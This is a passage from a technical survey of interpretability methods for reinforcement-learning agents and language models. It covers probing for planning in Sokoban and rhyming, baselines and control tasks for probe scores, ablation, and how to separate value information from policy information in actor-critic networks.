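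Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the 2024 network without using probes. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, they inspected all 96 channels of the network's memory, each of which holds one number for every square of the board. They found 59 "path channels", whose activity marks out future paths. A strong value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box (or the agent) will move right from that square. Wiping the stored values of the path channels at each step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also wiped a random 37 of the path channels, which still reduced the share by 41.3%.

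Directly editing the channels steered the agent at least as well as the probes had. The box channels scored 86.3%, against 82.5% for the earlier box probe, and the agent channels scored 53.2%, against 20.7% for the agent probe. The researchers attribute the agent channels scoring lower than the box channels to a flaw in the test, which included moves where the agent was pushing a box, even though the agent channels affect the action only when it isn't.

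The researchers then examined the weights that connect the channels. Some weights extend a path by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a path and erase it. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 let the agent solve a level of 40 by 40 squares, although it had trained only on boards of 10 by 10 (including the outer walls). This analysis supports the probe results more strongly than any further probe could, because the weights are the same whichever levels the agent plays. The account is still partial, because the researchers could not interpret 21 of the channels. They checked the meaning of the others against the agent's later moves, so this analysis also needed labels from the future. The same patterns appeared in four more networks trained from different random seeds.

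It is less certain what to call the process. Bush and colleagues saw the agent drop bad routes and concluded that it evaluates plans. The 2024 study found no sign that the network holds several complete plans at once, and no probe that could read a value for each plan. It concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't search in that sense. Both groups agree that the network contains a plan and that the plan affects its moves.

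### A new data set for every checkpoint

Bush and colleagues also probed for the concepts during training. They saved a checkpoint every million steps for the first 50 million, and for each one ran 1,000 new episodes to train the probes and 500 to test them. That came to about 75,000 episodes, compared with 4,000 for the finished agent. Each checkpoint needed new episodes because the definition of the label includes θ. The early agent may never reach a square that the finished agent will cross, so labels from the finished agent would be wrong for the early one.

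The probe scores rose early in training, during the same period that the agent began to solve more levels when made to wait before moving. Bush and colleagues took this as a sign that the agent uses these representations to plan. The shared timing is weak evidence by itself, since many things improve as an agent trains.

Comparing scores across checkpoints can mislead, because a new data set can change the score even when the network's response to each board stays the same. For example, in a yes-or-no version of the box concept, a probe might find 90% of the squares a box will leave and wrongly flag 5% of the others. Its macro F1 is 0.87 if boxes will leave 10% of the squares, but 0.92 if a busier agent pushes boxes off 30% of them. An early agent may also behave so erratically that its future is hard to predict from anything, in which case a low score reflects the behaviour as much as the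 representation.

The scores at 50 million steps were still somewhat below those of the finished agent, and Bush and colleagues suggested that the representations went on improving slightly. The finished agent's probes were trained on three times as many episodes, but that probably made little difference for such small probes. The change in the agent's behaviour is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gap. Separating it from a change in the network takes further tests that keep the boards fixed while varying the weights.

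### Planned rhymes in language models

Researchers use the same kind of label when they probe a language model for its own future output. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) describes probes that use a model's activations on a prompt to predict properties of the response, such as its length, before the model writes it. The correct label depends on the model's weights, and the researcher has to let the model finish writing to learn it.

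Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, gave models from three open families the first line of a rhyming couplet and let each model write the second. They trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word from activations at the line break, about eight tokens before the word appears. For the largest model in each family, the probes predicted the word clearly better from activations at the line break than from those at the token after it. On ordinary text, probes for the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

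To test whether the models use the information, Ma and Rui copied in activations from a run with a different rhyme. At the line break, this worked only on Gemma-3-27B, which switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of its completions (interval 48% to 78%, from five pairs of prompts). In all the other models, including Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters, edits at the line break had almost no effect, while edits at the last word of the first line worked well. Those models apparently attend back to that word when they produce the rhyme. A probe could succeed at the line break simply because information about the word had been copied there.

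The future rhyme influences the words before it. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, steered 23 open models towards another rhyme by editing one token near the end of the first line. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B continued a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards rhymes in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", so the change began several words before the rhyme. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), however, reports inconclusive results from using probes to predict a model's later activations, even when the probes were nonlinear.

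A Sokoban level is most like a prompt at its first move, when the researcher has chosen the board and can give the same one to every network. After that, the agent's moves determine which boards it sees, and the probe's data come from every step of the episode. Ma and Rui could collect all their line-break activations before the models had written anything, so the models' behaviour affected only the labels. Those labels were also easier to get, since a language model needs no simulator to generate the text that follows. But the prompt already contains the word that the second line must rhyme with, while a Sokoban board contains no comparably simple clue to where the boxes will go. This is partly why the Sokoban probes are more convincing evidence of planning.

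### Outside Sokoban

The Sokoban studies show that careful probing of an RL agent can work, even for concepts that depend on its future actions. But these studies had three large advantages. The agent sees the whole board, no chance events disturb its plans, and the network's memory has one position for each square, so the researchers knew where to look. The last advantage may not be essential. Bush and colleagues got similar preliminary results from a more ordinary convolutional network without recurrence, although they had to use directions four times as strong to edit it.

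Changing the game made more difference. Bush and colleagues trained their main design on Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. The agent sees the whole maze here too, but the maze refills with food whenever the agent clears it, and a random number of new ghosts appears. Probes for the agent's approach direction, defined as in Sokoban, found little. After some experimenting, the researchers had more success with a version of the concept that covers only the next 16 moves, but the probes' scores were still relatively low.

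They suspected that the agent plans as far as its next goal, such as a power pill or an edible ghost, and that this goal may be more or fewer than 16 moves away. If so, the probe's labels only approximate what the network represents. Trying concepts until one works also makes a lucky result more likely. An intervention could have tested the 16-move concept, but the published Mini PacMan results contain only probe scores and pictures of the decoded routes.

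## What a probe score should be compared with

Suppose a researcher probes two agents for whether a door in their environment is open or shut. Agent A keeps the door open 90% of the time, and its probe is 93% accurate. Agent B keeps it open half the time, and its probe is 70% accurate. Always answering "open" would be 90% accurate for A and 50% accurate for B. Recovery is the fraction of the gap between this baseline and perfect accuracy that the probe closes, which is (0.93 − 0.90) / 0.10 = 0.30 for A and (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.40 for B. B's probe therefore has higher recovery despite its lower accuracy.

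Recovery also depends on the policy, so it doesn't settle the matter. Suppose B's network carries a signal that is right 70% of the time, whether the door is open or shut. If B's agent began to keep the door open as often as A's, the signal would read "shut" wrongly in 27% of steps and correctly in 7%. The best probe would then always answer "open", whatever the signal, and recovery would be zero even though the signal had not changed.

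Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, helps somewhat. A's 93% could come from a probe that is right 93% of the time in both states, or from one that is always right when the door is open but right only 30% of the time when it is shut. The second probe's balanced accuracy is only 65%. B's 70% lies between 65% and 93%. Allchin reports balanced accuracy next to recovery to control for this kind of imbalance.

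### Guessing and raw observations

Beating the majority-class score shows only that a probe does better than a constant answer, and the score depends on which policy generated the frames. In Anand and colleagues' Atari data, always guessing the most common value earned an F1 score of 0.29 in Q*bert on frames from random play, but 0.06 on the trained agent's frames. In Pitfall, it rose from 0.07 to 0.16. A majority-class score from one policy's states therefore can't be used to judge a probe on another's.

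Fitting the same probe to the raw observations, as in the Sokoban work, avoids crediting the network with information the probe could read directly from its input. How much the probe can read there depends on the policy. In the two-room example, if the observation shows the room but not the key, a probe on the observations does no better than one that reads only the room. A probe on the network can then score at most two points higher on the agent's own states and at most 50 points higher on the balanced ones.

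An agent with a memory complicates this comparison. Its activations can beat the current observation simply by retaining an earlier one, so the observation probe should receive the same history. (Researchers can also divide a probe's score by the information available in the observations, which matters when they compare different concepts.)

### The same network before training

If a probe does as well on an untrained copy of the agent's network, training didn't make the concept easier to decode. The untrained network should process the trained agent's recorded observations. If it chose its own actions, it would reach different states, and a difference in probe scores could come from those states as well as from the weights.

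Anand and colleagues made this comparison on frames from agents that had trained for 50 million steps. Averaged over 22 games, probes on the trained agents' features had an F1 score of 0.27, against 0.38 for an untrained network and 0.11 for guessing. The trained features did worse than the untrained network's in 20 games, equally well in Asteroids and better in Tennis. The researchers call these results preliminary.

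A network with random weights keeps much of what is on the screen, while an agent can discard whatever doesn't help it earn reward. This can explain only part of the drop in probe scores, because the three largest drops came in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Venture, where the agents' average reward was zero or less. In Montezuma's Revenge the score fell from 0.68 to 0.07, slightly below guessing, so the agent had lost this information without learning to play.

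Probe scores can still correlate with performance when the task requires the probed concept. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (De Oliveira, Martins and colleagues, 2025) trained agents on the eight-tile sliding puzzle with pieces of a photograph in place of numbers. Agents with better probe scores also performed better, probably because an agent can't solve the puzzle without recognising the pieces.

When a model has had further training, the natural comparison for its probe score is the score from the same model just before that training. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes probes for facts about game boards in a language model trained by RL. Every score was higher than all 999 scores obtained with shuffled labels, so the activations carried the information. But for one of the harder concepts, the kind of strategic situation on the board, the score was almost the same before the RL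 training (0.686) as after it (0.684).

### Shuffled labels

Shuffling the labels and refitting the probe gives an estimate of how high a score can get by luck. With RL data, the researcher should move each episode's labels as a block. Suppose a test set has ten episodes of 100 steps, and a probe for the colour of the lamp gives one answer throughout each episode. It gets six episodes right, for 60% accuracy. Shuffling all 1,000 labels individually gives chance scores with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, which makes 60% look far better than luck. Shuffling by episode raises the standard deviation to about 16 points, so a score of 60% could easily be luck.

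Some labels have only one value per episode, such as whether a robot succeeds. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares probes that predict success with probes trained on shuffled outcomes. Vision-language-action (VLA) models control robots from camera images and written instructions.

Shuffling the labels can't expose a shortcut, because it also breaks the shortcut's link to the labels. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) uses probes of increasing size to predict the fraction of an episode still to come, 1 − t/T, where t is the current step and T the last. If a policy always finishes in about 100 steps, a probe will score very well on a network that only counts steps, even though it scores poorly on shuffled labels. Comparing the probe with a prediction made from the step number alone would reveal the problem. The step number would be a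 much less accurate predictor if the policy's episodes lasted anywhere from 50 to 200 steps.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, used shuffled targets to put continuous quantities on a common scale. They tested three designs of latent world model, a network that predicts how its own internal description of the environment will change after each action. The tasks were simple simulations, such as swinging a pole upright by moving the cart it stands on. For each model, they fitted small nonlinear probes for positions and velocities to 80% of the episodes and tested the probes on the rest.

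For the control, they gave a probe the true physical state as input and trained it on shuffled targets, then measured its error against the real ones. They expressed every other probe's error as a percentage of the control's. Most position errors were between 0% and 7%, and velocity errors were between 3% and 22%. Velocity can't be read from a single image, and when two of the models received only one image at a time, the velocity error rose to about 130%.

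Since shuffled targets have no connection to the input, the control can do little better than guess the average. Its error therefore reflects how widely the quantity varies in the data, which depends on the policy. Suppose a probe is always off by 2 degrees. If the pole spends equal time at every angle, a constant guess is off by 90 degrees on average, so the probe's relative error is 2.2%. If an expert holds the pole nearly upright, a constant guess might be off by only 4 degrees, and the same probe's relative error is 50%. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider reduced this problem by collecting their main test data with random actions designed to cover many states.

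Their control also takes only a few physical variables as input, while the models' activations contain between 192 and 1,536 numbers, so the control can't show how much a probe could memorise from the activations.

### Control tasks and word types

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for memorisation. A probe for parts of speech might find grammatical information in a language model, or it might learn that "cat" is a noun and "eat" a verb. For their control task, they gave each distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 used in the real task, and the word kept that tag wherever it occurred. A probe can do better than chance on the control task only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

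Their main results came from ELMo, an early language model. The control-task figures in the last two rows are the published accuracy minus the published selectivity.

| Probe and layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained layer | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

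The nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the random one, so its high score is weaker evidence that the network encodes grammar. Layer 1 had higher accuracy than layer 2 but lower selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, and that probes on layer 1 rely on it more. Their untrained layer nearly matched layer 2 on accuracy, and only selectivity clearly distinguished the two.

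Selectivity depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the activations came from a random model. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags remove the ambiguity of real language, where the same word can be a noun or a verb, and may leave a rather trivial task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations, which needs less tuning of the probe. This measure would still depend on the policy, since labels that hardly vary take few bits to encode.

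Control tasks only work if something in the data recurs, as words do in text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the method as assigning random labels to inputs. An input must keep the same label each time it occurs. If every occurrence got a new random label, no probe could beat chance on the test data, however much it could memorise.

In a small gridworld, each square can play the part of a word type. The robot that goes up the left wall and along the top makes decisions in only six squares. A linear probe with 32 activations can usually fit any labels for six squares, so its control accuracy will be 100% and its selectivity zero or less. In Sokoban, a whole board from a new level will almost never have occurred in training. If r is the share of test states that also occur in the training data, and c is chance accuracy, the highest expected accuracy on the control task is

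r + (1 − r)c

With four equally common labels, c is 0.25. The ceiling is then 92.5% for a repetitive agent with r = 0.9 and 32.5% for a wandering agent with r = 0.1. If a probe is 90% accurate on the real concept for both agents, its selectivity could be as low as −2.5 points for the repetitive agent but can't fall below 57.5 points for the wandering one, so the wandering agent's probe looks selective even if it memorises everything it can.

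Researchers could choose a smaller unit that recurs, such as the contents of a 3 × 3 patch of the board. They could also divide a continuous quantity like the pole's angle into intervals and give each interval a random label. These labels are easy to learn if there are only a few wide intervals, but if the intervals are very narrow, states again never repeat. Selectivity should therefore be reported with the chosen unit and the value of r.

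### Scrambled boards in Hex

Lovering, Forde and colleagues built a control another way in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022). They studied publicly available AlphaZero agents that play Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. AlphaZero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations before each move. The researchers chose nine patterns that Hex players learn. One is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one cell, the player connects the pieces by taking the other.

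For each pattern, a program made about 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and some without. Boards without it contained similar pieces in other places, so counting pieces wouldn't help a probe. The researchers then rearranged the cells of every board in the same random way, kept the labels, and trained new probes on the network's activations for these scrambled boards. Selectivity was the probes' accuracy on the original boards minus the new probes' accuracy on the scrambled ones.

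This control also covers comparisons with the raw board and with an untrained network. A linear probe on the raw board does equally well before and after scrambling, because its weights can be rearranged to match the cells. These networks had no built-in information about which cells are adjacent, so with random weights they would, on average, handle both versions equally well. A selectivity clearly above zero is therefore a sign of something learned in training. A convolutional network combines neighbouring cells from the start, so it would need an untrained copy as a separate comparison.

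Selectivity was high when a pattern was already connected to the edges and could win the game at once, and slightly lower when it could help only later. It was low for the two ladder patterns (ladders are forced sequences of moves along an edge), which occur in few positions and are easy for any probe to find. It was also lower for dead cells, which can't affect the result no matter who fills them, and captured cells, which effectively belong to one player already. The scores are slightly inflated because each comes from the layer with the highest test accuracy.

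To test whether the agent could use the patterns, Lovering and colleagues built 100 more boards for each one. In most of these tests, the agent wins if it plays the right reply and loses otherwise. By the end of training, it could use all seven helpful patterns to win. Filling dead or captured cells is useless, so the tests for those patterns measured whether the agent avoided doing so. It still filled them in 25% of those tests.

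The agent generally began to pass the behavioural tests for a concept before the probe scores rose. The researchers think tree search finds the winning moves first, and the network learns the concept later as it learns to imitate the search. A low probe score at that stage describes the network correctly but is weak evidence of what the whole agent can do.

A failed behavioural test is ambiguous too. Training rewarded the agent for winning, however many moves it took. In one position where it was certain to win, it took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. In such a position, it may fill a dead cell even if its network represents the cell as dead, because wasting a move doesn't change the result.

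Because a program made the boards, the agent's policy had no influence on how common each pattern was. But some of the boards might never occur in the agent's own games. Lovering and colleagues also didn't test whether failing to recognise a pattern on a particular board leads to a mistake there.

### A supervised network as a ceiling

A low score may mean that the architecture can't represent the concept, or that the observations don't contain it. Training a network of the same design directly on the labels tests both, and Allchin's capacity check on the GRUs served this purpose. In Anand and colleagues' study, the supervised networks had a mean F1 score of 0.82 on random play and 0.78 on the trained agents' frames.

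A researcher can normalise a probe score by expressing it as a percentage of the distance from a floor to a ceiling. The trained Atari agents' score of 0.27 is 24% of the way from guessing (0.11) to the supervised score (0.78). With the untrained network's 0.38 as the floor, it is −28%. Both percentages are correct, so a normalised score means little unless the researcher states the floor.

A probe can score above the ceiling. In Tennis, the probe on the agent's own features scored 0.66 and the supervised network scored 0.61. The supervised network can also learn the policy's shortcuts, such as detecting the room instead of the key. A high score would then wrongly suggest that the architecture can track the key, so the supervised network needs the same test on balanced states as the probe.

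### Replacing an activation with its mean

Ablation is a way to test whether a network uses some of its activations. The researcher replaces them with a fixed value, often their mean, and looks for changes in behaviour. The mean is

h̄ = Σ_s μ_π(s) h(s)

so the researcher has to choose a policy π for the average.

Suppose one unit in the two-room agent is 1 when the agent has the key and 0 otherwise, and the agent heads for the door whenever the unit is above 0.3. The agent has the key in half of the states it visits, so the unit's on-policy mean is 0.5. Fixing the unit at that mean makes the agent head for the door immediately, without the key. If an agent playing randomly has the key in only 5% of states, the mean over those states is 0.05, and fixing the unit there means the trained agent never heads for the door. Two researchers could therefore ablate the same unit and report opposite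 effects because they averaged over different states.

The mean may not correspond to any real state. If a network stores the cosine and sine of the pole's angle, their average over all angles is (0, 0), which doesn't correspond to any angle. The average over an expert's steps would be close to the values for an upright pole. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider recorded both random and expert episodes for the same tasks, so a researcher could easily have either average.

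Ablation also changes where the agent goes. When the activation is replaced with its on-policy mean, the two-room agent enters the right room without the key, a situation absent from the data used to compute that mean. A researcher can isolate the direct effect on each decision by holding the recorded observations fixed and comparing the action probabilities at each step. Letting the edited agent play and measuring its reward also captures the later consequences of those decisions.

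### Matching the comparison to the claim

Every reported score needs the source of its states, the share of each class, the accuracy within each class, and a split of the data by episode. The further comparisons depend on the claim:

| Claim | Comparisons it needs |
|---|---|
| A probe can read the concept from this layer | Majority class; labels shuffled by episode; a second source of states |
| The network holds more than its input makes plain | The same probe on raw observations, with the same history |
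| Training made the concept easier to read | Several untrained copies, given the same recorded observations |
| The probe didn't simply memorise states | A control task, with its unit and the share of repeated states |
| The agent failed to learn the concept | A supervised copy that succeeds on the same balanced test |
| One agent represents the concept better than another | Both networks on the same recorded observations, as well as on their own |
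| The agent uses the concept | An intervention, with the source of any mean and a random edit of equal size |

For the two agents with the door, this means giving both networks the same recordings, with the door open half the time, and fitting a new probe to each. If the concept is about future actions, each agent also needs its own labels.

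## Telling value information from policy information

Editing the Sokoban agent's memory along the directions that the probes had found changed its route, so those directions affected its choice of actions. A probe score alone can't show this, because in a network with a shared trunk, a concept that a probe can detect may affect the action probabilities, the predicted reward, both or neither.

McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) found an example of the last case in *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*. They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up objects, using a network whose policy head and value head shared one trunk. After training, states with similar rewards lay close together in the trunk's activations. An untrained network showed a similar ordering when its input was a compressed description of the camera image, which a separate network had learned to produce,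 so the ordering came from the input and not from training the value head.

### Gold and silver coins

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor with a coin at one end. The coin is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and equally likely to be gold (reward 1) or silver (reward 0.3). The robot moves once and gets the coin if it picks the correct side. Coins on the left sometimes roll away before the robot reaches them, so they are worth slightly less on average.

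The trunk outputs two numbers. The first, h₁, is 1 if the coin is on the right and −1 if it is on the left. The second, h₂, is 1 for gold and −1 for silver. The heads compute

log-odds of moving right = 4h₁

V = 0.6 + 0.05h₁ + 0.35h₂

The robot therefore moves towards the coin 98% of the time, whether the coin is gold or silver. It predicts a reward of 1.00 for gold on the right, 0.90 for gold on the left, 0.30 for silver on the right and 0.20 for silver on the left.

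A linear probe for "the coin is gold" is 100% accurate, with a recovery of 1. If a researcher erases the concept by setting h₂ to its mean of 0, the predicted reward moves by 0.35 in every state, to 0.65 on the right and 0.55 on the left. The action probabilities don't change, because h₂ isn't in the policy head's formula. Someone who saw only the probe score might conclude that the robot goes after gold.

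This happens because the value term in the training loss, (y − V)², depends on h₂, while the two policy terms don't. Only errors in the predicted reward therefore train the trunk to compute h₂.

Knowing the metal still helps the robot learn. The episode ends after one move, so δ is the reward minus the prediction. When the robot takes a silver coin on the right, δ is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. A critic that couldn't distinguish the metals would predict 0.65, making δ −0.35 for silver and +0.35 for gold. The algorithm would then discourage the correct move in half of these episodes and encourage it in the other half. These errors cancel on average, but they make the updates noisier. The concept can therefore affect how the robot learns its policy without affecting what the trained robot does.

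### Testing each head separately

The corridor example suggests a general test. Let p be the probe's direction and h̄ the mean activation over a stated set of recordings. Erasing the direction gives

h′ = h − p · [p·(h − h̄)] / ‖p‖²

The researcher then runs both heads on the original and the edited activations for the same recorded observations, and averages two quantities over the recordings:

D_π = ½ Σ_a |π(a|h′) − π(a|h)|

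D_V = |V(h′) − V(h)|

D_π is the amount of probability that moves between actions, and D_V is in units of reward. They have no common scale, so each needs its own comparison with random edits. A random edit should move the activations as far as the erasure did, a distance of ‖h′ − h‖. Erasing a random direction may be too weak a control, since the activations might hardly vary along it.

In the corridor, with every edit of length 1, the results are:

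| Edit | Change in action probabilities (D_π) | Change in predicted reward (D_V) |
|---|---|---|
| Erase "the coin is gold" | 0 | 0.35 |
| Erase "the coin is on the right" | 48 points | 0.05 |
| Random direction, on average | 12 points | 0.23 |

Probes decode both concepts perfectly. Erasing the metal changes the value more than a random edit does and does not change the policy, while erasing the side has nearly the opposite effect. In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) used the same kind of control on image classifiers, comparing the damage from removing a cluster of neurons with that from removing random groups of the same size in the same layer.

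The researcher can also shift a concept instead of erasing it. For example, changing h₂ from −1 to 1 makes a silver coin register as gold. The predicted reward rises by 0.70 and the policy again stays the same. Shifting is better if the mean activation doesn't correspond to any real state.

A small D_π can be misleading when the agent is already nearly certain. An edit that raises the log-odds of moving right from 4 to 6 is substantial, but the probability rises only from 98.2% to 99.8%. It is therefore worth reporting the change in log-odds too. (The raw scores that the policy head gives to the actions are less useful, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged.)

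The data can cause the opposite error. Suppose gold coins are usually on the right. A probe fitted with a penalty on large weights may then put some weight on h₁ as well, say p = (0.3, 1). It still classifies every coin correctly, but erasing its direction when a gold coin is on the right lowers the probability of moving right from 98% to 93%. The researcher might then wrongly conclude that the policy depends on the metal. Fitting the probe on balanced states reduces this risk.

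The researcher can check for a second copy of the concept elsewhere in the layer by fitting a new probe to the edited activations. If the new probe can still decode the concept, the erasure was incomplete, and a lack of change in either head's output is only weak evidence that the head doesn't use the concept.

Agents without a separate policy head can have the same problem. A deep Q-network predicts the future reward for each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. A concept that raises all the predictions equally changes how much reward the network predicts but not which action it takes. For these agents, the test should compare the change in the average prediction with the change in the differences between the predictions.

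### Attribution from the value head in CoinRun

In 2020, a group of interpretability researchers examined an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game where the player runs and jumps past buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin at the end of the level. The agent's network had a shared trunk and no memory, and it received one 64 × 64 pixel image at a time. Its last layer produced nine action scores and one value. Since the coin was the only source of reward, the value amounted to the probability of finishing the level, with a small discount for delay. After about two billion training steps, the agent failed roughly one level in 200.

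The researchers used attribution, which divides a network's output among the activations that contributed to it. If a is the vector of activations in one layer and F computes the value from them, the attribution is

a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The integral averages the value's sensitivity to each activation as all of them grow from zero to their actual levels. The entries add up to F(a) − F(0). For a gold coin on the right of the corridor, they are 0.05 for h₁ and 0.35 for h₂, which together account for the rise from 0.6 to 1.00. Attribution from the policy head would assign nothing to h₂.

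The researchers grouped the value attributions in the third of the network's five convolutional layers into a few directions, most of which matched objects in the game, such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left. They then looked for moments when the outcome of an action differed sharply from the value prediction, and found two errors that they called hallucinations. In one, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, registered as a coin, and the value rose from 95% to 98% for a single step. In the other, the player's own figure, crouching against a mottled background, registered as a buzzsaw, and the value fell from 94% to 85%.

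Neither error affected the agent's behaviour, which the researchers put down to how brief they were. That explanation leaves open whether the policy head responds to the same features, because a response lasting one step could easily have no visible result. Their next experiment is more informative. They edited the network's weights to remove one direction v from the input to the following layer, multiplying that input by

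P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

where I is the identity matrix. They then ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused it to fail.

| Agent | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

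Each edit acts as a control for the other, and both were precise. The extra failures with enemies moving right probably occurred because enemies can turn round. The researchers found these directions through the value head, but removing them changed the agent's actions, so the policy head depended on them too, and these concepts belong in the "both" category.

Removing the direction only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original agent failed on them in 32.20% of levels. Removing the direction raised the failure rate by only about 39% as much, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Choosing directions by their effect on the value would also probably miss any feature that affects only the actions. The value and action heads don't always depend on the same things. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement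 Learning*, which tested agents on altered versions of CoinRun and similar games, reports that an agent's actor and critic learned different proxies for the reward.

### Giving the actor and critic separate networks

An obvious way to avoid the confound is to train the actor and the critic as separate networks. The value error then can't change the actor's layers directly, so nothing in those layers is there to supply a value head. (Some RL methods train no critic at all.)

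In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) measured how separating the actor from the critic affects the information in each network. They trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 games, including CoinRun, with automatically generated levels. Each agent trained for 25 million steps on 200 levels of one game.

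Their measures use mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log [ p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y)) ]

Mutual information is zero when the variables are independent. In the corridor, h₂ shares one bit of information with the coin's metal and none with its side. Unlike a linear probe's score, mutual information includes information in any form, however hard it is to extract. Garcin and colleagues estimated mutual information at the end of training from 4,096 steps of each agent's own rollouts, using the distances between neighbouring points.

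In the table, Z is the vector of activations the heads receive, and Z′ is the same vector one step later. L identifies the level, A is the action taken between the two steps, and V is the discounted reward the agent went on to collect. The percentages are for proximal policy optimization (PPO) and compare each separate network with the shared trunk.

| Measure | What it captures | Separate actor | Separate critic |
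|---|---|---|---|
| I(Z;L) | Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| I(Z;V) | How much reward will follow | +37% | +41% |
| I((Z,Z′);A) | Which action led from one step to the next | +23% | −48% |
| I(Z;Z′) | Whether two sets of activations come from consecutive steps | −96% | +324% |

Garcin and colleagues explain most of this pattern with an imaginary assembly line. The agent inspects parts one at a time and accepts or rejects each, and the episode ends early if it accepts a faulty one. An ideal actor needs only two internal codes, one for "accept" and one for "reject". Whether one part is faulty doesn't help predict whether the next one is, so consecutive codes are unrelated. An ideal critic needs to encode how many parts are left, because that determines how much reward is still to come. This number falls by one at each step, so consecutive codes are closely related. It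 also helps identify the level, because levels have different numbers of parts. But it doesn't indicate whether the current part is faulty, so an agent given only this number would do best to reject every part.

From this they argue that a shared trunk generally can't be optimal for both heads. The argument depends on their definition of "optimal", which requires the smallest possible set of codes as well as the best performance. A trunk with spare capacity can hold both kinds of information, as the robot's trunk does in the corridor. Their experiments do suggest that sharing hurts performance in practice, since a separated agent outperformed a shared one with four times as many parameters.

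Information about the level matters because an actor can use it to memorise. Garcin and colleagues prove a limit on the gap between an agent's average return on its training levels and its average return on all levels:

gap ≤ √( 2D² · I(Z_A;L) / |L| )

Here Z_A is the actor's representation, |L| is the number of training levels, and every state's value is within D/2 of zero. If values lie between 0 and 10, then D is 20, and with 200 levels the limit is 2√I. An actor with one unit of level information (in natural logarithms) has a gap of at most 2, and reducing that information by 20% lowers the limit to 1.79. The actual gap may be far smaller, so the formula alone doesn't show that separated agents generalise better.

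The comparison between shared and separate networks is also imperfect because the shared network went through each batch of data three times, while the separate actor did so once and the separate critic nine times. Some of the critic's extra information about levels may come from seeing the same data more often.

### How the critic still affects the actor

The row for future reward doesn't fit the idea that each network keeps only the information it needs. The separate actor has 37% more information about future reward than the shared trunk, even though the trunk received a value error and the actor didn't. The critic has only about 3% more than the actor. The actor and critic differ widely in the other three rows. For example, the critic has about 1.7 times as much information about the level, and the actor has about 2.4 times as much about the action.

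The two networks used separate optimisers, so the critic could influence the actor only through δ (or PPO's smoothed version of it), which controls which actions become more likely. Garcin and colleagues considered two ways this could add value information to the actor. The critic might steer the policy towards states whose observations reveal more about future reward, or training on δ might make the actor better at extracting such information from any observation.

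To distinguish these, they measured the information in the observations themselves and calculated the fraction that the actor extracts:

C = I(Z_A;V) / I(O;V)

The shared trunk held 89.3% of the value information in its observations, and the separate actor held 90.1%, with standard errors of 2 and 4 points. Since the actor held 37% more value information than the trunk, its observations must have contained about 36% more than the shared agent's (1.37 × 0.893 / 0.901 ≈ 1.36).

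There is fairly good evidence that the critic influences data collection. When Garcin and colleagues gave the critic an additional objective that organises its activations by differences in value, the agent's observations usually contained more information about value. When they trained the critic to predict the game's dynamics, the observations usually contained more information about the actions. These objectives applied only to the critic, so they could affect the observations only through the policy. The amount of information about the level hardly changed, as expected, because an agent can't choose its levels. This bias in data collection generally made the agents perform worse.

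The evidence against better extraction is weaker. With those standard errors, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from an 8-point fall to a 10-point rise. The fraction also had little room to rise, because it was already near 90% and the researchers capped it at 100%.

Separating the actor from the critic therefore changes the data as well as the network. A probe for a reward-related concept could score higher on a separate actor just because that actor's observations make the concept easier to detect, so a fair comparison again requires running both networks on the same recorded observations.

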